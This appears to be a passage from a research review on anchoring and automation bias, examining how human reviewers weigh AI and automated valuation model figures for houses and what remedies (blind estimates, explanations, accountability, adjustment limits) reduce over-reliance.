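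### Larger tests and null results

According to Loschelder and colleagues, all 49 studies published by March 2016 had found that more precise numbers have a stronger influence. Even if the effect is real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, all 49 would succeed only about once in 56,000 attempts. Researchers probably ran other studies that failed to find the effect and went unpublished, or tried several analyses and reported those that worked. The effect could still be real, but the published studies would exaggerate it.

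*Anchoring in Payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016) tested for anchoring in 16 field studies of 21,997 people who chose how much to pay in real purchases. Suggested amounts sometimes influenced payments, but making the numbers more precise had no detectable effect. When the researchers asked another 3,174 people to imagine similar choices, anchoring was as large and reliable as earlier research had suggested. Experiments in which people imagine buying a house may therefore overstate anchoring in real purchases. The field results are weaker evidence about valuation, because customers choosing how much to pay have no correct answer to find.

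*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants that directly tested what makes anchoring stronger or weaker. Using a precise number had a small or null effect, as did paying people for accuracy, telling them which way to adjust, and putting the number on a different page from the question. Anchoring was stronger when the number was extreme or when something else demanded people's attention. It was weaker when the number was less informative, when people had help resisting it, and when they thought they knew more about the subject.

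These results suggest that a lender should worry less about how precise a figure is than about overloaded reviewers and figures that are far from the true value. They also complicate the earlier evidence on saved effort. Röseler and colleagues found that time limits did not significantly increase anchoring, but here a second mental task did. Working fast may affect a reviewer differently from having to think about something else.

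*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, includes 1,280 that compared high numbers with low ones. The two groups' answers differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect that remained large after corrections for unpublished studies. Seeing $550,000 rather than $420,000 therefore tends to change people's estimates. The average does not measure the difference between seeing $487,350 and $490,000, so it should not be taken as evidence about precision. The results also varied greatly, and about 94% of the variation was more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

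The meta-analysis and the metastudy come from the same project, and an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, combined them. Their results differ on incentives, which lenders can control. Across published studies, anchoring was weaker when participants had incentives, but in the new experiment incentives made little difference. Studies that pay participants may differ from other studies in many ways, and those differences can look like an effect of payment when the studies are compared. An experiment designed to isolate each cause avoids this problem, which is a good reason to give its result on precision more weight than a count of published successes.

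Precision does sometimes matter. The 400 estate agents in the study by Frech and colleagues responded to the precision of a seller's price under a plan fixed in advance, and so did the online buyers in the experiment by Leib and colleagues. Some of the disagreement between studies may arise because people infer things about a seller from the number of digits in the price, but can infer less from a number that simply appears in a question.

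### A seller's price and a model's estimate

The way a seller states a price can tell a buyer something useful. In six studies with 1,580 participants, Lee, Loschelder and colleagues (2018, *Too precise to pursue*) found that people were less willing to start negotiating with someone who had named a precise price, because they expected that person to be inflexible. Records of 11,203 properties were consistent with this. Lee and colleagues also cite research in which sellers used round prices to signal that they would take less for a quick sale. A buyer who bids further below an asking price of $490,000 than below one of $487,350 may therefore be reading the seller correctly.

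A valuation model does not bargain, so a reviewer cannot infer flexibility from how precise its figure is. A reviewer is also supposed to find the right value, whereas a buyer wants to pay as little as possible, and the most a buyer would pay for a house is not an estimate of what it is worth.

Zhang and Schwarz found that a number's precision had little or no effect when people believed a computer had produced it, or when the person giving it seemed untrustworthy or uncooperative. Lee and colleagues mention this result only briefly, but it is the most relevant one in the bargaining literature. If it holds for valuation models, experiments with sellers overstate how much precision matters to a reviewer. But Zhang and Schwarz published their work in 2012 and 2013, and people's expectations of computers have changed since then. Someone who thinks of a valuation model as a sophisticated expert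 might interpret its precise numbers the way people interpret a competent seller's.

A lender also should not expect experienced reviewers to distrust a very precise figure as the estate agents did. Loschelder and colleagues think this reaction depends on having a person to judge and on a market where round numbers are usual. They doubt it would appear in stock trading, where very precise prices are normal. Such figures are also normal in a review queue, so a reviewer who sees one like $487,350 at the top of every file has no reason to find it strange.

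Suppose the laboratory effect carried over in full, and a precise figure cut the reviewer's movement away from the model's figure by a quarter. If the reviewer's typical error is 6% and the model's is 8%, the best weight on the model's figure is 0.36. A reviewer who would give a round figure that weight would give a precise one a weight of 0.52. The typical error of the final value would rise from 4.8% to about 5.1%, which a lender would struggle to notice. For the burned house, where the reviewer's blind estimate of $390,000 is right, the signed value would rise from about $425,000 to $441,000. The extra $16,000 is a real loss of accuracy, but the other $35,000 of the error comes from giving the model's figure the usual weight of 0.36 when that figure did not reflect the fire.

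### Rounding and error ranges

Rounding may have another benefit, which doesn't depend on anchoring. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) recruited 1,300 people to read short news items containing six important numbers. They assigned half to see exact numbers, such as 41,282, and half to see each number rounded to one leading digit, such as 40,000. They then asked everyone to recall the numbers, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the exact number. Readers who had seen the rounded numbers were over 20 percentage points more likely to be correct.

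Reviewers often have to remember a model's figure while reading an inspection report or comparing recent sales, and a round number like $490,000 may be easier to remember. However, the experiment tested memory, and a round number helps less when reviewers can look back at the screen. An easily remembered figure might even have more influence on the value a reviewer writes down.

How far to round is a separate decision. Rounding $487,350 to one leading digit gives $500,000, a change of $12,650, or about a third of the model's typical error. Rounding to two digits gives $490,000, a change of only $2,650. In surveys by Nguyen and colleagues, people generally preferred two or three leading digits when a word such as "million" replaced the zeros, but wanted more digits when the number appeared in full. Reviewers may therefore find $490,000 too crude, even though the model isn't accurate enough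 to justify a finer figure.

If a round figure encourages reviewers to move further from it, rounding will make valuations more accurate when the reviewer knows the street well and less accurate when the reviewer's own estimates are poor. The reviewer in the earlier example with a typical error of 12% already gave the model too little weight, and giving it even less would make the final value worse.

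In a direct test, reviewers would estimate a house's value before seeing the model's figure, randomly assigned as $487,350 or $490,000 and shown with or without its typical error of $39,000. Showing the error should remove most of the effect of the precise figure if that effect comes from false confidence, but not if it comes from reviewers thinking on a finer scale. The files would need to include both ordinary houses and houses with damage the model had missed, and the researchers would need to know what the houses were worth. Otherwise they could tell whether reviewers changed their estimates more, but not whether they did so in the right cases.

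How an error range is written could matter as much as whether it is shown. The range for the illustrative house, calculated to the dollar, is $448,362 to $526,338, so adding it would put three precise numbers on the screen instead of one. A range of $450,000 to $525,000 would give the reviewer nearly the same information. Either version could mislead someone who takes its ends as the limits of a reasonable opinion. The burned house is worth $390,000, and a reviewer who has valued it correctly might raise the estimate to $450,000 to get inside the range. Reviewers can't be expected to remember that about a third of sale prices should fall outside the range unless the screen displays this.

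## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance and ways to reduce it

To show that people rely too much on a machine, an experimenter has to know when the machine is wrong and what people would have done without it. Few experiments establish both. Many also overlook the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. That mistake matters when judging a remedy, because reviewers could avoid accepting any bad valuations by rejecting all of them, including the good ones.

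### Flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999, using the simulated flights described earlier. Students without the automated aid provided a comparison for omission errors. Skitka saw no such comparison for commission errors, because those students never received the aid's false instructions. However, the reported averages allow a rough one. On the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong, students with the aid responded correctly to about 5.6 and students with only the instruments to about 11.8, so these events were easy for anyone watching the instruments. On the other 88 events, the aid raised the average from about 72 correct responses to 83.

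The students followed the aid even though they did not think it was nearly perfect. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Of the students, 23% obeyed all six false instructions, and only one obeyed none. A reviewer who doubts a valuation model may therefore still copy its figures.

Professional pilots did much the same. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, and afterwards they said the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

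These experiments are more than 25 years old and used machines that issued alarms and instructions. In more recent work, participants had to check figures produced by AI, which is closer to reviewing a valuation.

### When a correction takes extra work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people leave more of an AI's errors uncorrected when correcting them takes effort. The original paper's findings are more complicated. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen attributed a figure to an AI and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

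Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. The second condition resembles a departure rule on a small scale, because accepting a figure took one click but rejecting it required finding a replacement.

Participants who had to enter a replacement value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for participants' characteristics. The safety report mentions only that they accepted more wrong figures. Having to supply a replacement probably makes people check whether they have one, which would deter careless rejections as well as justified ones.

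Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave similarly if they had to document and justify each rejection of an AI's recommendation. To avoid this problem, they suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones it flags. A property reviewer who noticed fire damage could then reject the $487,350 valuation without having to produce a new one.

The participants caught some kinds of error much better than others. They spotted 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. On one table the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Much of the apparent deference to the AI in this experiment may therefore have been a lack of knowledge. Everyone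 saw the AI's figures, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

Participants who disliked AI and automation rejected more figures, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Their suspicion helped because four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong. It would help much less with a valuation model that is badly wrong on one file in fifty. Requiring people to enter a value might look better than it did here if most figures were correct, because preventing wrong rejections would then matter more.

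### Pathologists and continuous estimates

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, as in house valuation, a model's figure could be slightly or badly wrong, and a reviewer could move part of the way toward it. The 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others.

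The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, since a common method of DNA sequencing requires that share of tumor cells. They counted it as automation bias when an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. In 29 others, the AI led an expert to replace a wrong answer with a correct one.

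By that count the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet it reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had no time limit. Both results can be true because the count doesn't register improvements that don't cross the 25% cutoff. Similarly, a lender that refuses loans above 80% of a house's value could get valuations that are better on average but put more loans on the wrong side of the limit.

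The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates, including those on which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so it understates how often wrong advice misled an expert who had started out right. It may also include changes that the AI did not cause, since no group repeated the task without the AI and some experts would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second look anyway.

That gap also affects the weight on advice. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' own first answers had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates 0.44. Suppose an expert first says 40% for an image that is really 30% tumor cells, and the AI's estimate is 28%. On a second look without the AI, the expert might happen to say 33%, which is closer to the truth. That answer has moved 7 of the 12 points toward the AI's estimate, so the formula would give a weight of 0.58 to advice the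 expert never saw. Part of the measured 0.44 probably comes from changes like this, which would have happened without the AI.

Even at face value, 0.44 is below the 0.5 benchmark for equal accuracy, so it is not obviously too high. The experts still moved toward the AI's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own, which is better evidence of a problem. They moved less in those cases, so they had some ability to recognize bad advice, but not enough to ignore it.

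Experts with more experience, and those more confident in their first answers, relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A lender therefore can't reliably treat a reviewer's confidence in a signed valuation as evidence of independent checking.

### Crowdworkers, cadets and professionals

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted switches to follow wrong advice as automation bias, and found a rate of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. This design ties the change to the advice more closely than a comparison across two weeks does, because participants had already answered the same case before seeing the advice. However, it covers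 only commission errors, and its percentages are not comparable with the pathologists' 7% because the task and the counting method were different.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers from Amazon's online marketplace, Mechanical Turk, on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of it, and the four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier work came from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

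That is plausible, and it is a good reason not to apply percentages from online workers directly to valuers. But experts both know more and care more, so the pattern could reflect knowledge, motivation or both. Expertise also doesn't give full protection, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals working with realistic displays.

### Holding people accountable

People who copy a machine's answer because nobody will ask about the result should do so less if they have to answer for it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer automation errors.

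Accountability worked less well with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing it had no significant effect on performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this is weak evidence that accountability works. The researchers found the pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Professionals who already take responsibility for the outcome may also gain little from an experimenter's reminder, and the same could be true of licensed valuers.

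What people are accountable for also matters. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla write in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but can make decisions worse when people try to anticipate what someone else wants. A reviewer who expects an auditor to compare every signed value with the model's can satisfy the auditor by copying the model. If the auditor compares signed values with later sale prices instead, copying the model will satisfy the auditor only when the model is right.

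Paying for accuracy is a milder form of the same remedy. In the greenhouse gas experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The offer did not meaningfully change how often participants accepted wrong figures or rejected right ones. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so this is a poor test of what a valuer would do with a salary or a license at stake.

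### Answering before seeing the advice

A blind estimate could reduce over-reliance by making people think before they see the machine's answer. The best-known support comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analyzed the answers of 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions.

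Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, along with an explanation. Others used one of three designs intended to force them to think. They either answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. Another group worked without AI. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw the advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using the other three designs.

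The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient. The middle row is an approximate calculation from the other two, given that the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions.

| Questions | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, and they seem to have lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the advice was right. Overall accuracy barely changed. The 5-point loss is uncertain because it comes from rounded averages, but it shows why the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong on only 5% of questions, the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. They could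 still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer cost ten times as much as rejecting a right one, as it might for a mortgage on a burned house.

The experiment also provides less evidence about blind estimates than its reputation suggests, because the 48% pools all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so waiting 30 seconds may have worked as well as answering first. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were the ones people liked least, and participants who enjoyed effortful thinking gained more from them on the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient.

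A newer and more direct test, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect. It asked 298 online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Everyone saw the same 15 cases, and the AI was wrong on four of them. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest had to give their own answer first. Answering first raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58%. It raised overall agreement with the AI much less, and that increase fell just short of statistical significance. This suggests that answering first did little to stop people from rejecting correct advice.

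Spillner and colleagues think people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Low motivation doesn't easily explain the result. Participants had nothing at stake beyond a fixed payment, but those who didn't care could have kept their first answer, which would have lowered agreement with the AI.

Other comparisons have favored answering first. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with an AI less often, and another in which answering first improved performance. Lower agreement is not always good, though, and performance can improve because people accept more right advice, even if they also accept more wrong advice. Together, these experiments do not justify promising that blind estimates will make reviewers less deferential.

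Blind estimates can also identify cases to recheck, even when making them doesn't change the reviewer's final answer. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study switched to the AI's answer about 35% of the time when it differed from their first answer. If people usually kept an answer that the AI agreed with, the reported averages imply that first answers differed from the AI's in roughly 40% of cases, and that those cases included about six in ten of the AI's errors. A disagreement rule, which compares the first answer with the AI's, would have sent all those cases for a second look, but a departure rule, which uses the final answer instead, would have missed every case in which the participant switched.

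Sending disagreements to a second reviewer would have taken considerable time. The AI was probably right and the person wrong in more than half of them, so the second reviewer would have spent much of the time confirming the AI's answer. The rule would take less time with a reviewer who values houses well and a threshold that ignores small gaps.

### More time

Rosbach and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with help from an AI. People with less time stayed closer to the AI's predictions, while the answers of those who knew more about the subject differed more from them. Other experiments had mixed results, and some found that people relied on automation less when time was short.

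The pathologists faced a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The estimated weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. Hurried experts had a good reason to rely more on the AI, so the increase may not be a bias that more time would cure. When they worked without the AI, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3. If the AI's typical error was also 13.6 points and its errors were independent of theirs, the best weight to give it would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56, an increase close to the one observed.

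Wrong advice overturned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The average error in those cases was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, which Rosbach and colleagues take as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. An increase makes sense, but with so few cases and such widely spread errors, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

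In the greenhouse gas experiment, participants who took longer accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. They were more accurate overall once the researchers controlled for other characteristics, although most of the figures were wrong, which again favored anyone who rejected a lot. Participants also chose how long to spend, so diligence or doubt could explain the pattern as well as the extra time. A lender that gives reviewers ten more minutes per file cannot assume they will use the time to look at the photographs.

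### Explanations

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, an explanation was not enough for people to reliably notice the AI's mistakes. The screen listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized, and the AI's mistake was always to miss the one with the most carbohydrate, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed. Yet when the AI was wrong, participants who were immediately shown its advice and explanation chose the right ingredient on only 8% of questions, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanation made matters worse.

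Spillner and colleagues did include such a group. Their explanations listed the three facts about a student that best supported the AI's prediction, and these had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, perhaps because a list of supporting facts makes a wrong prediction look reasonable and leaves out whatever counts against it. A valuation screen would have the same weakness if it explained $487,350 by pointing to the floor area, the location and a recent sale next door, but didn't mention that the house had burned.

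The explanations did affect how much participants said they trusted the AI, raising trust among those who had answered first and slightly lowering it among those who had not. But reported trust correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often participants followed the AI. A lender that surveys its reviewers about their trust in a model will learn little about how they use it.

Bad explanations can also lead people to reject good advice. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which misleading explanations lowered performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

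These results fit poorly with the demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in which a list of the algorithm's features helped people judge when to deviate from its forecasts. People in the meal experiment had a similar opportunity, but most did not use it. A list of inputs may help only if reviewers know to look for what is missing from it. A lender could, for instance, ask reviewers to record any feature of the house that is not among the model's inputs.

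The meal experiment also tested a version that told participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this and the explanation alone. Printing the typical error of $39,000 beside a valuation costs almost nothing and may still be worth doing, but a lender shouldn't rely on it as the main safeguard.

### Limiting adjustments and withholding advice

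Some remedies address the opposite concern, that people reject algorithms too readily. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. This is known as algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts, which made them more willing to use it and so improved their forecasts. This worked even when people could make only slight changes, and allowing larger ones made the algorithm little more appealing.

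Allowing small adjustments could therefore be an easy way for a lender to get reviewers to use a good model they distrust. Limiting the adjustments makes people less likely to reject correct advice, partly by preventing them from acting on their own errors, but it also prevents them from correcting the model's large errors. If reviewers could change the $487,350 valuation by at most 10%, the lowest value they could sign for the burned house would be about $438,600. The house is worth $390,000, so even a reviewer who valued it correctly would have to sign a figure more than 12% too high. Such a limit needs an exception for houses with a serious defect, such as referral to a second valuer. If using the exception requires much more work than staying within the limit, the exception becomes another departure rule.

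McLaughlin and Spiess proposed withholding uncertain advice, which leaves the reviewer free to choose any value. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied this approach with clinicians. It reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more problems that were there (false negatives). Withholding a prediction can remove a correct warning as well as a misleading one. Reviewers might also take the absence of a warning as reassurance, which would be an omission error. A lender that hides uncertain valuations should therefore tell reviewers why the figure is missing.

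## Property valuers and home price estimates: experiments, records and a case

The most useful experiment for a lender would randomly assign licensed valuers to see or not see an AVM's figure, then compare both groups' valuations with later sale prices. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Researchers have instead tested how valuers and estate agents respond to asking prices and earlier opinions, and have searched millions of mortgage records for appraisals that match a number somebody wanted.

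### Asking prices

In the best-known experiment, Northcraft and Neale (1987) showed students and estate agents different listing prices for the same house, then had them tour it and estimate its value. Both the students and the agents gave higher estimates when the listing price was higher.

Later researchers often measure this pull with an anchoring index. They show one group a high number and another a low one, then divide the difference between the groups' average estimates by the difference between the two numbers. If the groups would otherwise have given similar estimates, the index equals the average weight on advice, and nobody has to make a blind estimate. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for students. The paper suggests that the students had so little idea of prices that they deliberately used the list price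 as a clue, which is reasonable. That justification is weaker for the agents, who know more about prices.

*The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions* (Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues, 2026) tested 170 Polish property professionals, including 77 licensed valuers. Five experts valued an apartment from a short description, at PLN 217,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about PLN 13,000. The other participants read the same description followed by a proposed price of either PLN 139,000 or PLN 295,000, six standard deviations below or above the experts' average. Their valuations averaged PLN 195,882 after the low price and PLN 267,508 after the high one. The anchoring index, which is the difference between these averages divided by the difference between the proposed prices, is 71,626 / 156,000, or 46%. A few very high answers raised the second average, and the index is 40% when calculated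 from medians.

That is a lot of weight to give a price 36% away from the experts' average, but Kazak and colleagues deliberately left the apartment's location out of the description, so the proposed price may have been the best information participants had. Also, 54% of those who saw the high price held a valuer's license, compared with 38% of those who saw the low one. Kazak and colleagues do not say they assigned people to the two prices at random.

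They conclude that experience gave no protection, but their test cannot show this. They correlated experience with valuation error, counting overvaluations as positive and undervaluations as negative. If experienced people resisted both prices, their errors would be less negative in one group and less positive in the other, and these changes would tend to cancel out in the correlation. A better test would calculate the index separately for experienced and inexperienced participants.

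An 1875 land survey of Istanbul comes closer to the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Kazak and colleagues cite research by Ünveren and Baycar (2019) showing that door numbers influenced the values officials gave to otherwise identical properties.

### An earlier expert's opinion

An AVM's figure is more like a colleague's estimate than a seller's asking price. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant piece of industrial land, and gave some of them an anonymous expert's earlier valuation. Those who saw it gave values that differed from the others' in the direction that anchoring predicts, but the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that appraisers don't simply copy another expert's figure, though the earlier valuation may still have had an effect.

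Tidwell and Gallimore (2014) ran a randomized experiment, again using vacant industrial land. They varied whether appraisers received an anonymous expert's opinion and whether they could use CoStar, a database of commercial property information. Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How (2019), in *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems*, report that the database seemed to reduce the influence of the expert's opinion, though they do not give the size of the effect. Appraisers with the database also considered a larger number of comparable sales.

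The database may have worked by improving the appraisers' evidence rather than by reducing their bias. If better evidence cuts a reviewer's typical error from 12% to 6%, the best weight to give a model with a typical error of 8% falls from 0.69 to 0.36. In that case, a reviewer is right to move less toward the model after looking up recent sales. Lenders may help reviewers more by making those sales easy to find than by warning them about anchoring.

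### Valuation software

Researchers have also built software to reduce anchoring. The first attempt that Evans and colleagues describe, by George and colleagues in 2000, failed. When people used it to value a house, their valuations stayed as close to the asking price as before, even with a warning message.

Lausberg and Dust (2017), in *Reducing the Appraisal Bias in Manual Valuations with Decision Support Systems*, had more success. According to Evans and colleagues, the sample was 43 experts and 46 novices, who valued an office building after seeing a low book value. One version of the software was a plain calculation sheet, and another added a warning about anchoring and a slider for changing the final value. The full version also guided users through each step and made them compare sources of market data. Its users took longer, and their values were significantly less dispersed. The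 warning alone gave less convincing results.

Evans and colleagues adapted the plain and full versions for South Africa. They invited 1,345 valuers and 183 students to value a fictitious office building in Cape Town, and analyzed usable answers from 42 valuers and 46 students. The documents mentioned a pending sale at R11 million, a deliberately low price. The table shows the average value in each group, with the standard deviation as a percentage of that average in brackets.

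| Participants | Plain version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Valuers | R14.52m (15.0%) | R14.30m (12.9%) |
| Students | R13.41m (15.4%) | R12.40m (13.3%) |
| Everyone | R13.91m (15.6%) | R13.37m (14.8%) |

The spread was smaller in both groups with the full version, but differences this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.885 for the whole sample). If the software had reduced the influence of the low R11 million price, people's average valuations should have risen. They were lower with the full version, though this difference could also be due to chance.

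A smaller spread is a poor measure of success because anchoring can also reduce the spread. If every reviewer gives a weight of 0.5 to the same figure, their final values will be half as far apart as their blind estimates. Reviewers who all copied $487,350 would agree perfectly even when that figure was wrong, as it was for the burned house. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure anchoring directly. To do so, they needed to vary the price that participants saw, as Kazak and colleagues did, and check whether the software reduced the difference between the groups.

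The full version ended by explaining anchoring and inviting participants to change their value. Of the 41 people who used it, 16 changed their value, but nine of those lowered it, toward the R11 million. Only three of the 21 valuers made a change, and only one of them raised the figure. For a lender, a warning about anchoring is likely to do little if it doesn't tell reviewers whether their values are too high or too low.

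### House prices predicted by AI

In several recent studies, people estimated house prices with an AI's help, although none describes its participants as valuers. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses data that Guo and colleagues published in 2025. Their 437 participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses without help, then revised all 12 estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. With these estimates, the AI's predictions and the actual sale prices, researchers can calculate how far people changed their estimates and whether they did so in the right cases. But, as in the experiment with pathologists, no group made a second estimate without the AI's help.

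In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants either followed the AI's price or entered their own. Their errors tended to be larger when they entered their own. This fits the view that people often reject good advice, but participants chose when to reject it, and they may have done so mostly for houses that were hard for anyone to value. Errors were also larger when the researchers hid three of a house's ten features. A lender's reviewer, by contrast, often has photographs that the model lacks.

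*Comparables XAI* (2026) reports interviews with five people who worked in real estate and had an average of six years' valuation experience. They were open to AI valuations but wanted explanations, preferably comparable sales and adjustments, which they could check quickly. This would suit the way they normally work, but comparable sales that support the model's figure could still leave out the fire.

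### Appraisals that match an estimate exactly

Mortgage records cover far more valuations than any experiment, and the appraisers knew that real loans depended on their valuations. *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) studied American appraisals from 2013 to 2017 for homeowners replacing an existing mortgage. Before the appraisal, the homeowner and loan officer agree on an initial estimate of the home's value for the loan application. Rules forbid telling the appraiser this number.

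In about 2 million of these applications, from homeowners who were not taking out much extra cash, around 7.5% of appraisals exactly matched the initial estimate. A simulation showed that coincidence and rounding could not explain these matches. Excluding recently sold homes, where the appraiser and the homeowner might both have relied on the old sale price, made little difference. Somebody had probably told many of these appraisers the estimate.

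Some appraisers matched the estimate more often than others. Almost 40% of appraisers never matched it, including about 15% of those with at least ten appraisals. Part of this would arise by chance, because an appraiser with a 7.5% chance of a match on each appraisal would have no matches in ten appraisals 46% of the time. Loan outcomes are some further evidence that appraisers differed. Borrowers were slightly more likely to fall seriously behind on their loans when the home was valued by an appraiser who often matched the estimate, although this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

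The 7.5% may understate the influence of the initial estimate, since an appraiser who moved only halfway toward it would not count as a match. It may also include appraisers who found a range of plausible values and chose the homeowner's number from within it. In either case, the estimate came from people with an interest in the loan, not from a machine.

Some lenders compared the homeowner's estimate with an AVM's. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little mention that a lender might automatically reject an application if the homeowner's estimate was less than half or more than twice the AVM's value. With an AVM value of $487,350, this rule would accept any estimate from about $244,000 to $975,000, so it would catch a missing digit but little else.

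### Anchoring or the incentive to approve a loan

An appraiser whose valuation matches a number they were given may have anchored on it, or may want the loan to go through. Anchoring should pull valuations both up and down toward the number, but an appraiser trying to save a loan has a reason to match it only when an honest valuation would be lower.

Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found more matches when the initial estimate was above an AVM's value, when the loan was large relative to the value of the house, and when a lower valuation would have raised the borrower's costs. When the initial estimate was below the AVM's value, appraisers tended to go above the initial estimate. These patterns suggest that appraisers responded to incentives. But a loan officer has more reason to leak the initial estimate when a low valuation would cause trouble, so the same patterns could appear if appraisers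 anchored on it unintentionally. Matching was not associated with more loan approvals or more work for the appraiser, though unobserved differences between loans may have hidden such links.

Home purchases provide better evidence, because the appraiser always knows the agreed price from the contract. In *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues examined 6.5 million purchase appraisals from 2013 to 2017 and the 25.3 million comparable sales that supported them. An appraiser selects several sales, adjusts each price for differences from the house being appraised, and decides how much weight to give each adjusted price.

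Suppose the adjusted prices of three comparable sales are $470,000, $480,000 and $490,000, and the contract price is $488,000. An equal average gives $480,000, which could threaten the purchase. If the appraiser ignores the lowest price and weights the other two at 20% and 80%, the value is exactly $488,000. Appraisers used unequal weights to reach the contract price for over 69% of properties where an equal average would have fallen short. They used unequal weights to raise the value much less often when the equal average was already high enough.

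Eriksen, Fout and colleagues then compared each appraiser's valuations for different clients. Appraisers were most likely to use weights that confirmed the contract price for the lenders, loan officers and brokers they worked with most often. Simple anchoring does not explain this difference, because appraisers see the contract price whether or not they know the client. They may want future business, but it could also be that regular contacts pass on useful information about the house, or that appraisers know which of them will challenge a low valuation and create unpaid work.

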